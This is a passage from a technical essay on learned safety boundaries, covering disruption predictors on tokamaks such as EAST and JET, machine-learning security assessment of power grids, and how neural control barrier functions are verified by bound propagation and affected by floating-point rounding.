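A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and nuclei. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and electric current, which puts large forces and heat loads on the surrounding structures. In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain that disruptions mostly reduce the operating time of today's machines but could threaten the integrity of much larger ones, such as the international tokamak ITER.

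A disruption usually follows a chain of smaller problems, such as magnetic instabilities and a build-up of impurities that cool the plasma. These show up in measurements of current, radiation and magnetic fluctuations before the plasma collapses, but physicists do not understand the chain well enough to calculate a reliable limit. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (Ai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing physics-based predictors fall far short of what operators need, so researchers train predictors on records of past discharges instead.

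During a discharge, the predictor calculates a score from the latest few milliseconds of measurements. If the score is above a threshold, the control system injects a large amount of gas or a shattered frozen pellet to limit the damage. Some responses are milder, such as on J-TEXT, a small Chinese tokamak, where one predictor closes the valve that feeds gas to the plasma when it predicts a disruption caused by excessive density. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) reports an average warning time of about 40 milliseconds for its system.

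The threshold is a learned safety boundary, and the failure set is the disruption. Protective action takes time, so an alarm can come too late. The gas system on EAST, a larger Chinese tokamak, needs about 10 ms. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) gives a minimum of 30 ms for JET, the large European tokamak in Britain, and *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses 40 ms for ITER. Researchers generally count an alarm that leaves less time than this as missed.

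A disruption predictor makes a permissive error when it misses an alarm and a conservative error when it raises a false one. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, note that even a false alarm can cause some damage, because the machine ends a healthy plasma abruptly. A missed alarm is worse because nothing limits the damage. On JET records, the network in *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* gave false alarms in 10.1% of cases and missed alarms in 4.4%. A lower threshold would have reduced missed alarms but increased false ones.

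False alarms are also hard to define. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that false alarms in replayed JET discharges tended to occur close to real plasma instabilities. The plasma recovered in those cases, so the alarms count as errors, but an operator might have wanted the warnings.

### Live results and the effect of the wall

JET ran a learned disruption predictor called APODIS live after replacing its carbon wall with a metal one similar to ITER's. APODIS is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* quotes a success rate of 85.38%, a false alarm rate of 2.46% and an average warning of 350 ms. A learned boundary can therefore work on a large machine in real time, although this one missed about one disruption in seven. Determining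 whether the new wall made APODIS better or worse would require figures for the same predictor with both walls.

Researchers at EAST later ran a predictor alongside normal experiments, then tested it in dedicated control experiments. At KSTAR in South Korea, researchers have connected their predictor directly to the protective system in plasmas carrying about a million amperes.

Comparing machines gives some idea of how much the wall matters. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the same type of neural network on records from three tokamaks. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disruptive discharge gets a higher score than a normal one, was 0.973 on EAST and 0.947 on DIII-D, which has a carbon wall, but only 0.801 on Alcator C-Mod, which has a molybdenum wall. In about 40% of the disruptive sequences from C-Mod, the measurements looked much like those from normal operation. Zhu and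 colleagues attribute most of these sequences to molybdenum impurities, which can make the plasma collapse within a few tens of milliseconds.

The machines also differ in size and magnetic field, so the wall cannot explain the whole gap. But a new wall can introduce disruptions that are rare in the old records and give little warning. On DIII-D, most recorded disruptions followed a magnetic disturbance that had stopped rotating with the plasma. A predictor trained only on such disruptions would be unlikely to recognise a sudden collapse caused by molybdenum.

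### Moving a predictor to another tokamak

A new tokamak has no disruption records of its own, and a large one may not survive many disruptions while it collects them. Ai, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* that a predictor from another machine works badly if used unchanged. In their replayed tests, the quickest way to get a good predictor for the EAST tokamak was to take one trained on another tokamak, J-TEXT, and train it further on EAST data.

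Zhu and colleagues tested which data carry over from one fusion machine to another. They trained a disruption predictor on thousands of normal EAST discharges but only 20 disruptive ones, and added more than a thousand discharges from DIII-D and C-Mod. The AUC on EAST was 0.959, close to the 0.973 they got with all the EAST data. They concluded that normal behaviour is specific to each machine, while disruptions have features in common. If so, a predictor on a machine that has changed may still detect many disruptions but also flag the machine's new normal behaviour as dangerous.

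Ai and colleagues (2024) tested a predictor that operates from a machine's first discharge. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the measurements into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The network reconstructs measurements less accurately when they differ from those it learned from, so a large error triggers the alarm. It can learn from normal discharges alone, but it also uses disruptive ones when they are available.

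The researchers took 350 EAST discharges from 2015 to 2019, ordered them by date and treated the first as if it were the first on a new machine. They started with a network trained on J-TEXT and retrained it after every discharge, giving the most recent discharges the most weight. Each version predicted only the next discharge.

The threshold had to change as well. In one disruptive discharge, the J-TEXT network had an average error of 1.57 during normal operation and 33.2 shortly before the disruption. After training on 200 EAST discharges, these figures were 0.068 and 9.4. The network had become much better at telling the two phases apart, but a threshold that suited the first version would have been too high for the later one and might have raised the alarm too late. The software therefore calculated a new threshold from the normal part of the previous discharge:

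threshold = the larger of 2m and m + 8s,

where m is the average error and s is its standard deviation. For a discharge like this one, 2m falls from 3.1 to 0.14 as the network learns.

On the first discharge, the predictor raised an alarm immediately because its network, trained on J-TEXT, classified normal operation on EAST as abnormal. When this happens, operators have to confirm that the machine is behaving normally before the software raises the threshold for the next discharge. A similar problem occurred around the 201st discharge, when EAST reversed the direction of its main magnetic field. The network's training data had included no such plasma, so its error on normal measurements jumped. The error fell again as the network trained on discharges with the reversed field.

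The table compares the results with those of predictors trained on plenty of data from the machine they were tested on. All of these results come from replayed records.

| Training | Tested on | Minimum warning | Disruptions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample J-TEXT data | J-TEXT | 10 ms | 92.50% | 10.00% |
| Ample EAST data | EAST | 20 ms | 86.00% | 3.50% |
| J-TEXT data, then retraining after every EAST discharge | EAST | 20 ms | 85.88% | 6.15% |

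The adaptive predictor detected almost as many disruptions as the one trained on plenty of EAST data, but its false alarm rate was about three-quarters higher. The false alarms came from discharges in which the machine's operation had changed or the plasma was briefly disturbed. Disruptions were missed because the alarm came too late, except for a few where it came at the very start of the discharge, which the researchers also counted as misses. In the late cases, the warning signs lasted less than 20 ms, so a faster gas system would help more than better training. The rates cover all the discharges together, so they do not show how the predictor did just before and just after the field reversal.

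If a discharge starts with unusually large errors that are still below the adaptive threshold, the software recalculates the threshold from the first 100 ms of that discharge. A plasma that is already going wrong could therefore loosen its own limit, much as the faulty F-16 assistant moved the limits that were supposed to restrain it.

A good predictor also reduces the supply of training data. When the gas injection prevents a disruption from running its course, Ai and colleagues can train on the normal part of the discharge but get no usable examples of the warning signs, which come only from missed disruptions. In live operation, it may also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false, because the injection ends the plasma either way.

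### Accuracy on unfamiliar EAST discharges

The clearest fall in alarm performance comes from a study of a single machine. In *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several predictors on part of a set of 640 EAST discharges, then tested them on 97 others from the same set and on 668 further discharges. They then combined all 1,308 discharges, split them the same way and trained the predictors again. One predictor used only ordinary measurements, one used only video of the plasma, and one used both. A fourth learned from the one that used both during training but needed only the measurements when running. The table shows the share of disruptions detected at least 10 ms in advance, followed by the false alarm rate.

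| Predictor | First test set | 668 further discharges | After retraining on the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 95.8% / 8.2% | 78.0% / 21.5% | 81.6% / 13.6% |
| Video | 87.5% / 2.7% | 86.0% / 9.7% | 91.8% / 6.8% |
| Both | 100% / 2.7% | 94.5% / 10.9% | 93.4% / 3.4% |
| Measurements, taught by the combined predictor | 91.7% / 2.7% | 75.0% / 10.5% | 79.6% / 4.8% |

The predictor that used only measurements missed 1 of 24 disruptions in the first test and 36 of 164 in the second. The first test set was so small that one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by four percentage points, so the true fall could be smaller or larger than these figures suggest. But every predictor detected a smaller share of disruptions in the second test, and false alarms at least doubled for each.

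Some of the detections may also have been luck. In training, Chen and colleagues treated the plasma as safe until 200 ms before a disruption, but on the further discharges, the measurement-only predictor's successful alarms came an average of 1,716 ms before the disruption. A predictor that gives false alarms in a fifth of normal discharges will probably also give some in discharges that happen to disrupt later, where they would count as successful.

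The comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar discharges, not between old and new ones, so it does not measure how quickly a predictor loses accuracy over time. It shows how much a good test result can depend on test cases that resemble the training data. Adding video helped more than retraining did. The combined predictor detected 94.5% of disruptions in the further discharges without retraining, while the measurement-only predictor detected 81.6% after retraining. The combined predictor needs about 8 ms for each calculation instead of 4 ms, which matters when the warning may last only 20 ms.

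Chen and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of HL-3, a newer Chinese tokamak. The study's title describes the conditions there as a "drifting data environment". According to Chen and colleagues, deep learning still gave reliable warnings with limited training data, but their summary includes no alarm rates to compare with those from EAST.

### The security boundary of a power grid

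A grid's operating point is the combination of all its generator outputs, loads and voltages at one moment. The point is secure if the grid would survive a sudden fault, such as a short circuit that takes a line out of service. The security boundary separates secure points from insecure ones.

Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, connect a city to its only power station. At a demand of 90 MW, the grid is secure because either line could carry the whole load if the other failed. At 110 MW, the grid is insecure even though both lines are within their limits, because a fault on one would overload the other.

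Real grids also have to stay stable in the seconds after a fault. Engineers check this with a time-domain simulation, which calculates how every generator responds from moment to moment. In *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge, 2024), simulating one fault took 19.6 seconds on a standard model of the New England and New York grids with 68 buses, the points where lines, generators or loads connect. The trained classifier assessed 22 faults in 87 ms. But the speed advantage depends on the simulator. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) cites an average of 0.2 seconds per simulation for the same grid.

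*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) describes how engineers usually train such a classifier. They collect operating points from records and generate more by computer, simulate a list of faults at each point, and label the point secure or insecure. The classifier then learns to predict the label from the conditions before the fault. A few grid operators, including some in Canada and in the European iTesla project, tried such classifiers in control rooms with promising results. In 2019, most operators still relied on stricter limits that they could calculate without simulating what happens after a fault.

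People decide where the boundary lies before learning begins. One common test uses the largest angle between the rotors of any two generators after a fault, because generators whose rotors drift too far apart no longer run in step. Arowolo and colleagues label a point unstable if the angle reaches 360°. Za'ter and colleagues use a stricter formula that puts the limit at about 295°, and others use 180°. Two classifiers for the same grid can therefore label the same point differently even if neither makes a learning error.

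As in fusion, missed alarms are more serious than false ones. Za'ter and colleagues note that a missed alarm could end in a blackout, while a false one may only lead operators to take unnecessary precautions.

### When the layout of the grid changes

If one of the city's two lines is out for maintenance, the other can still carry 90 MW, but a fault on it would black out the whole city. This lowers the security boundary from 100 MW to zero, although demand is unchanged. A classifier whose only input is demand cannot classify both layouts correctly.

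Za'ter and colleagues tested this in simulation with 22 layouts of the 68-bus grid, training on all but one. Most of the algorithms scored far worse on the left-out layout than on any other, with decision trees, random forests and support vector machines affected most. Much of this difference is not visible in the averages over all 22 layouts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their own method averaged about 0.95 and a support vector machine 0.85.

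The left-out layout was deliberately very different from the standard one, which made it a hard test. But the training data also included an equally unusual layout, and the results for that layout did not stand out in the same way. The failure therefore seems to come more from the missing training data than from the unusual layout.

Za'ter and colleagues decide when to retrain by calculating how much a new layout differs from those in the training data. If the difference is above 16, they update the classifier. With this check, the very low score disappeared, and the scores for the other layouts hardly changed. They found the threshold of 16 by experiment on this one grid, so another grid would need its own.

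Grid layouts change often. Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023), in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, examined 24 hours of records from a large American utility. They counted 137 changes in line status and 46 bus splits or merges, an average of about one change every eight minutes. The grid had about 17,000 lines, so most of these changes probably had little effect on security far away. In a separate test on generated data, they found that several common methods for detecting faults and attacks gave false alarms after ordinary layout changes, while a method that took the layout into account did not. The methods that gave false alarms detect anomalies rather than predict security, but they fail for the same reason as security predictors that ignore the layout.

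Arowolo and colleagues tested a related problem, a fault that was not on the training list. They used a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on 100 million artificial data tables. Engineers give it labelled examples along with the new case instead of retraining it for each grid. When the researchers added ten simulated examples of the new fault, the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on secure and insecure points, was 87.3%. For faults at a location where it had no examples of other faults, the figure was 80.0%. It still misclassified 16% of the insecure points as secure in the first case and 22% in the second, so these ten examples are not enough for an operator to rely on the model alone. The researchers advise operators to check its output before acting on it.

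### Why operating records say little about the boundary

Grid operators keep their grids secure almost all the time, so their records contain few insecure or nearly insecure points. A classifier trained on such records can score well without learning where the boundary is. For one fault in the study by Arowolo and colleagues, only 1% of the simulated points were insecure, so a classifier that labeled every point secure would have been right 99% of the time. An established method that covered all 22 faults at once came close to labeling every point secure and detected only 3.1% of the insecure points, while the foundation model detected 58.9%.

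Engineers can simulate more points, but random ones rarely land near the boundary. Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018) studied a small grid with 14 buses and five generators in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*. If each generator's output can change in steps of 1 MW, the grid has about 2.5 million operating points for a single pattern of demand. Only 1,457 of them, or 0.06%, were close to the boundary, but these were enough to determine the whole secure region. A random sample of 10,000 points would include about six of these boundary points. A 162-bus grid has about 7 × 10²⁹ operating points, too many to check.

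Thams and colleagues set the boundary at a damping ratio of 3%. The damping ratio describes how quickly oscillations die away after a small disturbance, and at 3% each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before. Because the ratio is a number, each operating point has a distance from the boundary as well as a label. The researchers use this distance in a "directed walk", which starts at an arbitrary point and repeatedly changes the generator outputs in the direction that brings the damping ratio closest to 3%. The steps get shorter as the walk approaches the boundary, and the algorithm collects the points it finds there.

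Researchers had long assumed that training on points near the boundary made classifiers better. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, found no published evidence for this and ran the comparison. They trained small decision trees on 10,000 simulated points chosen in one of three ways: spread evenly over all operating points, drawn at random near known boundary points, or collected by directed walks, which put about 80% of the points close to the boundary. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

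| Training points | 39-bus grid, evenly spread test | 39-bus grid, boundary test | 162-bus grid, evenly spread test | 162-bus grid, boundary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Around known boundary points | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The trees trained on evenly spread points scored very well on similar points but badly near the boundary. If half of the boundary points were secure, calling all of them secure would score 0.67. Training on points from directed walks improved the boundary scores and reduced scores elsewhere little or not at all. The boundary test points also came from directed walks, which may have favoured that method. In a separate test on the 162-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues used equal numbers of secure and insecure training points, and the boundary score rose from 0.59 to 0.85. A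 score of 0.85 still means many errors near the boundary, where the operator most needs the classifier.

Fusion researchers cannot use this method because a directed walk needs a simulator that reliably labels any point, and no one has such a simulator for disruptions. The alternative is to take a real plasma close to disruption many times, which operators of large tokamaks try to avoid.

### Does regular retraining solve the problem?

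Engineers who use learned boundaries can argue that an outdated boundary only needs fresh data, and the evidence partly supports them. When retrained after every discharge, the J-TEXT predictor detected nearly as many disruptions on EAST as a predictor trained there, and it also handled the reversed magnetic field. Updating the grid classifiers removed the worst score in the 2024 study.

The reply is strongest for power grids, because operators usually know when the layout has changed and can simulate new examples. But producing those examples can take longer than the new layout lasts. Arowolo and colleagues estimate that labelling 12,000 examples of one fault takes about 40 minutes on one processor. A large grid may have a thousand possible faults, and labelling examples for all of them would take almost a month on one processor or 40 minutes on a thousand. On the grid that Li and colleagues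 studied, the layout would have changed about five times in 40 minutes. Operators can prepare for planned maintenance, but a storm can take out several lines in a combination that nobody has simulated.

On a tokamak, retraining has to wait for new discharges, and the old boundary stays in use during the first of them. The field reversal on EAST was planned, so its date was known, but impurities or a worn wall may change the plasma gradually. The disruptions that the predictor helps prevent also leave fewer examples for retraining it. More data may not restore the old accuracy. After Chen and colleagues doubled the number of discharges, the measurement-only predictor still missed 18% of disruptions. Its alarm threshold had also moved from 0.61 to 0.24, so the retrained predictor was a new boundary that would need its own safety check.

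Operators therefore need protection after a change, until the first reliable update. A grid operator can simulate the most dangerous faults directly or return to the stricter calculated limits, which means carrying less power. A tokamak operator can begin with less demanding discharges. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work on predictions for a machine with no records of its own high-performance plasmas. In that work, the best predictions for those plasmas came from combining the machine's low-performance discharges with high-performance ones from other machines.

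## Whether a learned boundary can be reproduced and verified

Critics also object that neither the training of a learned boundary nor its safety check is reproducible. These are separate problems, because training that gives a different result each time may still produce a boundary that engineers can prove safe every time. Even a correct proof about a neural network may not cover the program that runs on the machine, because the program rounds its numbers.

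### Why the same data can give different boundaries

Suppose engineers have two records of a vehicle approaching a wall at 10 m/s. In one, the vehicle started braking 12 m away and stopped in time. In the other, it started 8 m away and hit the wall. Any boundary between 8 and 12 m fits both records. If the training algorithm starts from a random guess and adjusts it only until it fits both records, a guess of 5 m ends up just above 8 m, and a guess of 15 m ends up at 12 m. If the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop. The larger boundary makes the vehicle brake 2 m earlier than necessary, and the smaller one lets it hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Both boundaries score perfectly on the data, a problem that machine learning researchers call underspecification.

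Training a neural network usually starts by setting its thousands of weights at random. More records narrow the range of boundaries that fit, but with several state variables there are always gaps between the records where those boundaries can differ.

The order of the training data also affects the learned boundary. Training usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose software begins with a braking estimate of 5 m/s² and moves it halfway towards each new measurement. If the measurements are 4 and then 6, the estimate goes to 4.5 and then 5.25. If 6 comes first, the estimate ends at 4.75. At 10 m/s, the estimated stopping distance is 9.5 m with the first order and 10.5 m with the second.

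Parallel arithmetic is a less obvious cause of differences between training runs. A graphics card divides a long sum among many processors and may add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The computer rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. The difference is tiny at first, but it can grow over thousands of training steps.

Engineers can remove the first two causes by recording the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices. To remove the third, they must make the computer add in a fixed order, which is usually slower. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents a software framework for training controllers with safety filters. The framework's automatic tests check that the same seed reproduces 100 steps of a simulated run. They do not check whether training reproduces a learned boundary,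 because the framework's own safety filter uses a formula that people wrote.

A fixed seed also does not improve the result. Engineers whose seed produces the 8 m boundary will get 8 m every time. They learn more by training with several seeds and comparing the boundaries.

### How much repeated trainings differ

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, using a simulated cart that has to balance a pole without leaving its track. A neural network learned by trial and error to estimate how long the cart could avoid failure, and a threshold on this estimate served as the safety boundary. They trained each design five times with different seeds.

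They then sampled states and measured how many met the conditions for a barrier function. The table gives the results for three designs. The last column shows how long the cart avoided failure when a controller chose actions at random and the learned boundary filtered them.

| Design | Controller's score (maximum 500) | States that met the conditions | States labelled safe | Steps with random actions and the filter |
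|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 493 ± 14.8 | 47.6% ± 14.0 | 76.7% ± 14.6 | 9.4 ± 0.2 |
| Network with limited output range | 500 ± 0 | 75.2% ± 13.0 | 47.7% ± 14.1 | 21.3 ± 14.4 |
| Basic network with extra training on failure states | 465 ± 48.0 | 60.3% ± 4.6 | 59.5% ± 4.8 | 21.3 ± 11.2 |

With the limited output range, all five training runs produced a controller with a perfect score, but the boundaries differed considerably, so an engineer could not have detected the difference from the controller's performance alone. It is unclear from the table whether the figures after ± are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard errors, the standard deviations across the five runs are more than twice as large as the figures shown.

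This experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed on a fixed set of data. A network that learns by trial and error collects its own data, so each training run also used different states. The boundaries in the table were also poor. When Tan and colleagues combined the limited output range with the extra training, about 100% of the sampled states met the conditions, so the share could vary little. Two boundaries that both meet the conditions can still classify different states as safe. Some failures also still occurred when this design filtered random actions.

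### What a proof has to check

To prove that a neural control barrier function is safe, engineers have to show two things:

- The function is negative at every state in the failure set.
- At every state where the function is not negative, some available action keeps its rate of change at or above −α(h).

The braking formula h = d − v²/(2a) is easy to verify. If d is negative, h is also negative, because v²/(2a) cannot be negative. Full braking keeps h constant. These two facts cover infinitely many states. A neural network has no comparably simple formula, so engineers need a computer to check it.

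Testing many states is not enough to verify a learned boundary, because the safety conditions may fail between the tested states. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) describes two ways to close these gaps, one of which is to sample so densely that the conditions cannot fail between neighbouring samples. Suppose a condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at each sample and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. It then holds everywhere within 0.01 of each sample. Covering a square with sides of length 1 takes about 5,000 samples on a regular grid, and covering the equivalent region in four variables takes 100 million.

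The other way is to have an algorithm search the whole region for a counterexample, which is a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and search again. They stop when the algorithm proves that no counterexample exists.

Both approaches need equations for how the machine moves. Tan and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a boundary safe if the machine's behaviour is a complete black box. Physicists have no equations that reliably predict a tokamak disruption, so no such proof is possible for the disruption predictors.

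### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output for a region of states at once. It starts from the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it replaces the curved response with two straight lines, one never above the curve and one never below it.

Straight lines can bound a neuron's output more tightly when the range of inputs is smaller. For example, if a neuron computes tanh(x), an S-shaped curve, for inputs between 0 and 1, the line joining the ends of the curve lies below it and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. These two lines are at most about 0.09 apart. Redrawn for inputs between 0 and 0.5, they are at most about 0.02 apart.

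The limits can still be too loose to settle the question. Branch-and-bound deals with this by dividing the region:

1. Calculate limits on the barrier function and on the safety condition over the region.
2. If the limits show that the conditions hold everywhere in the region, mark it as proved.
3. If they show that a condition fails, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the steps for each half.

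The second condition is harder to check than the first because it involves the network's slopes as well as its value. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) calculate separate limits for the network's value, its slopes and the machine's motion, then combine the worst cases.

The braking formula shows how this simplification loses precision. For states 15 to 16 m from the wall at speeds of 9 to 10 m/s, the rate of change of h under full braking is −v + v, which is exactly zero. Software that bounds the two terms separately places the first between −10 and −9 and the second between 9 and 10, so its lower bound on the sum is −1. In this region h is at least 5. If α(h) = h, the condition requires the rate plus h to be at least zero. The calculated lower bound is −1 + 5 = 4, so the region passes.

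Between 10 and 11 m, however, h can be as low as zero. The lower limit is then −1, which is inconclusive. Halving the range of speeds raises the limit to −0.5, and halving it again raises it to −0.25. Further halving never raises it to zero for the piece that contains the state at 10 m and 10 m/s, so this method cannot prove that the boundary is correct, even though it is.

A slightly more cautious boundary solves the problem in this region. If engineers use h = d − v²/9, the vehicle must start braking 11.1 m away at 10 m/s instead of 10 m. The second term becomes 10v/9, which is between 10 and 11.1, so the sum cannot be negative and the region passes without being split. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues train their networks to satisfy the conditions with a small margin, and they accept a smaller safe set.

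### Network sizes and running times

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues published a faster version in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (November 2025). They extend the straight-line limits to the network's slopes, which keeps track of how the terms vary together. They also replace the equations of motion with straight-line approximations and add a guaranteed limit on the error. Their regions are triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and the software splits each one along its longest edge. A straight-line limit is always lowest at a corner, so the software only has to check the corners.

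Running on an ordinary desktop computer with a small graphics card, the method proved the networks safe in all six test problems, which had two, three or four state variables. The table compares the method with dReal, an older solver that works with the exact conditions instead of linear bounds.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
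| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The new method was more than 300 times as fast on the two problems that both methods could solve. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, while most of the smaller ones took around one millisecond. But the slowest problem, which took about 36 minutes, used a small network and needed three million regions. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier function or the safety condition was close to zero.

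The number of state variables is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Branch-and-bound needs fewer regions than a full grid because it leaves easy regions large, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the time and memory their method needs still grow exponentially with the number of variables. For the eight-variable racing car, engineers would probably have to rely on statistical checks of sampled states instead.

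### How often unverified boundaries failed

Wang and colleagues compared several ways to compute a boundary for a pendulum that a motor has to keep within limits on its angle and speed. The problem has only two state variables, so they could check the safety condition at a million evenly spaced states.

| Method | Proof | States that failed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse numerical grid | none | 1.9% | 5 s |
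| Fine numerical grid | none | 0.0064% | 104 s |
| Neural network, method of Dawson and colleagues | none | 0.0013% | 585 s |
| Neural network with an exact solver | attempted but never completed | 0.77% | 5,312 s |
| Neural network with bound propagation | completed | 0% | 1,214 s |

The unverified network from Dawson and colleagues' method failed at 13 of the million states. Both numerical grids failed at more, although neither uses a neural network, so computing a boundary by a conventional method does not make it correct everywhere. Where the proof succeeded, the verified boundary enclosed a larger safe set than Dawson and colleagues' method did, but a smaller one than the fine grid did.

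A failure at 13 states in a million may not matter, because the pendulum may still recover from a state where no permitted action satisfies the barrier condition. Dawson and colleagues use this argument to defend their own unverified networks. They cite a theory that small, scattered violations cause only temporary overshoots, which engineers can allow for by shrinking the safe set. In their supplementary material, however, they write only that this theory "may generalize" to their kind of function. They also looked for violations on two-dimensional slices of the state space. For a drone with nine state variables, they varied two and set the other seven to zero, so their plots cannot show how common violations are elsewhere.

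### Whether a proof survives retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers need a new proof after retraining, even if the new boundary looks almost the same. Wang and colleagues use software that tries to prove the network safe after every 20 training passes through the data. If a region fails, the software adds its centre to the training data. For the pendulum, the proof succeeded after 240 passes, and each attempt took 16 seconds on average.

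The objection that training is random also matters less if engineers can repeat the proof. Two seeds may produce different boundaries, but engineers can be sure that either one is sound if they can prove it safe, without having to reproduce it by training again.

The result can depend on the verifier's settings. The algorithm of Shakhesi and colleagues stops splitting a region when it becomes very small, and reports its centre as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid function that it would have accepted with a smaller minimum region size. It never accepts an invalid function, so this kind of irreproducibility wastes time but does not reduce safety.

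Engineers can sometimes reuse part of an old proof. Suppose the old proof shows that the safety condition holds with a margin of at least m. After a small update, the new function's value differs from the old one by at most e and its slopes by at most s. If the machine's state changes at a rate of at most F, and α(h) = γh, then the new margin is at least

m − sF − γe.

If this is zero or positive, the condition still holds wherever the old proof established it. The old proof must also have covered a thin band of states just outside the old boundary, because the new safe set may include some of them. The old function must also have been below −e throughout the failure set.

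At 10 m/s, the cautious braking boundary, h = d − v²/9, has a margin of about 1.1. If an update changes the 9 to 9.5, the vehicle brakes 10.5 m away and the margin falls to about 0.5, so the condition still holds. If the update changes it to 10.5, the vehicle brakes 9.5 m away and the margin is about −0.5, so the new boundary is unsafe. A boundary that was exactly right would have no margin, so any update that moved it towards the wall would make it unsafe.

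This approach suits small adjustments to an existing network. Training from a new random start may change every weight, and engineers would then have to calculate e and s over the whole state space, which is itself a verification problem. They could also keep the old subdivision and recalculate the limits in its final regions. Since each split replaces one region with two, only about half of the regions a verifier examines are final. If the new network needed no further splits, the engineers would save roughly half of the checks. On the problem with three million regions, that would cut the time from 36 minutes to about 18, which is useful but would hardly change how often they could update the boundary.

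Engineers can save old counterexamples as test cases and rerun them all within seconds, but a network that passes still needs the full verification before release.

### From the verified network to the running program

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but the program that runs on the machine rounds its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a correct proof about the ideal network need not hold for the program.

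The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1, but a computer can get 0 or 1 depending on the order in which it does the arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ that can be stored is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that rounds down therefore turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On some systems, it can change from one run to the next.

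Careful verifiers widen their limits to allow for rounding, but mainly so that the limits contain the exact answer. In this example, a verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1 and so does not widen its limits, even though the program may produce 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the usual methods can miss a possible output when the order of operations is unknown or varies. They suspect that the order with the most extreme result is, in general, too hard to compute.

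They also showed that someone could deliberately build a network that passes verification but behaves differently on certain computers. None of the verifiers they tested caught every such network. When engineers receive a trained boundary from a supplier, a certificate for the ideal network would not rule out a hidden fault of this kind.

Accidental errors are a smaller problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found wrong verdicts on image-recognition networks that nobody had tampered with, but only by searching for inputs extremely close to the point where the network's answer changed. A safety boundary with some margin is much less exposed. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

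(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes),

in whatever order the computer adds them. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 256 numbers no larger than 1, the error is at most about 0.004. In the example with 2⁵³, the numbers are so large that the same formula allows an error of about 4. Engineers can therefore limit the size of the weights, add up the possible errors over all the layers, and require a proof with more margin than that. The formula does not apply if the software library replaces the sum with a different calculation to save time, as some do for image processing.

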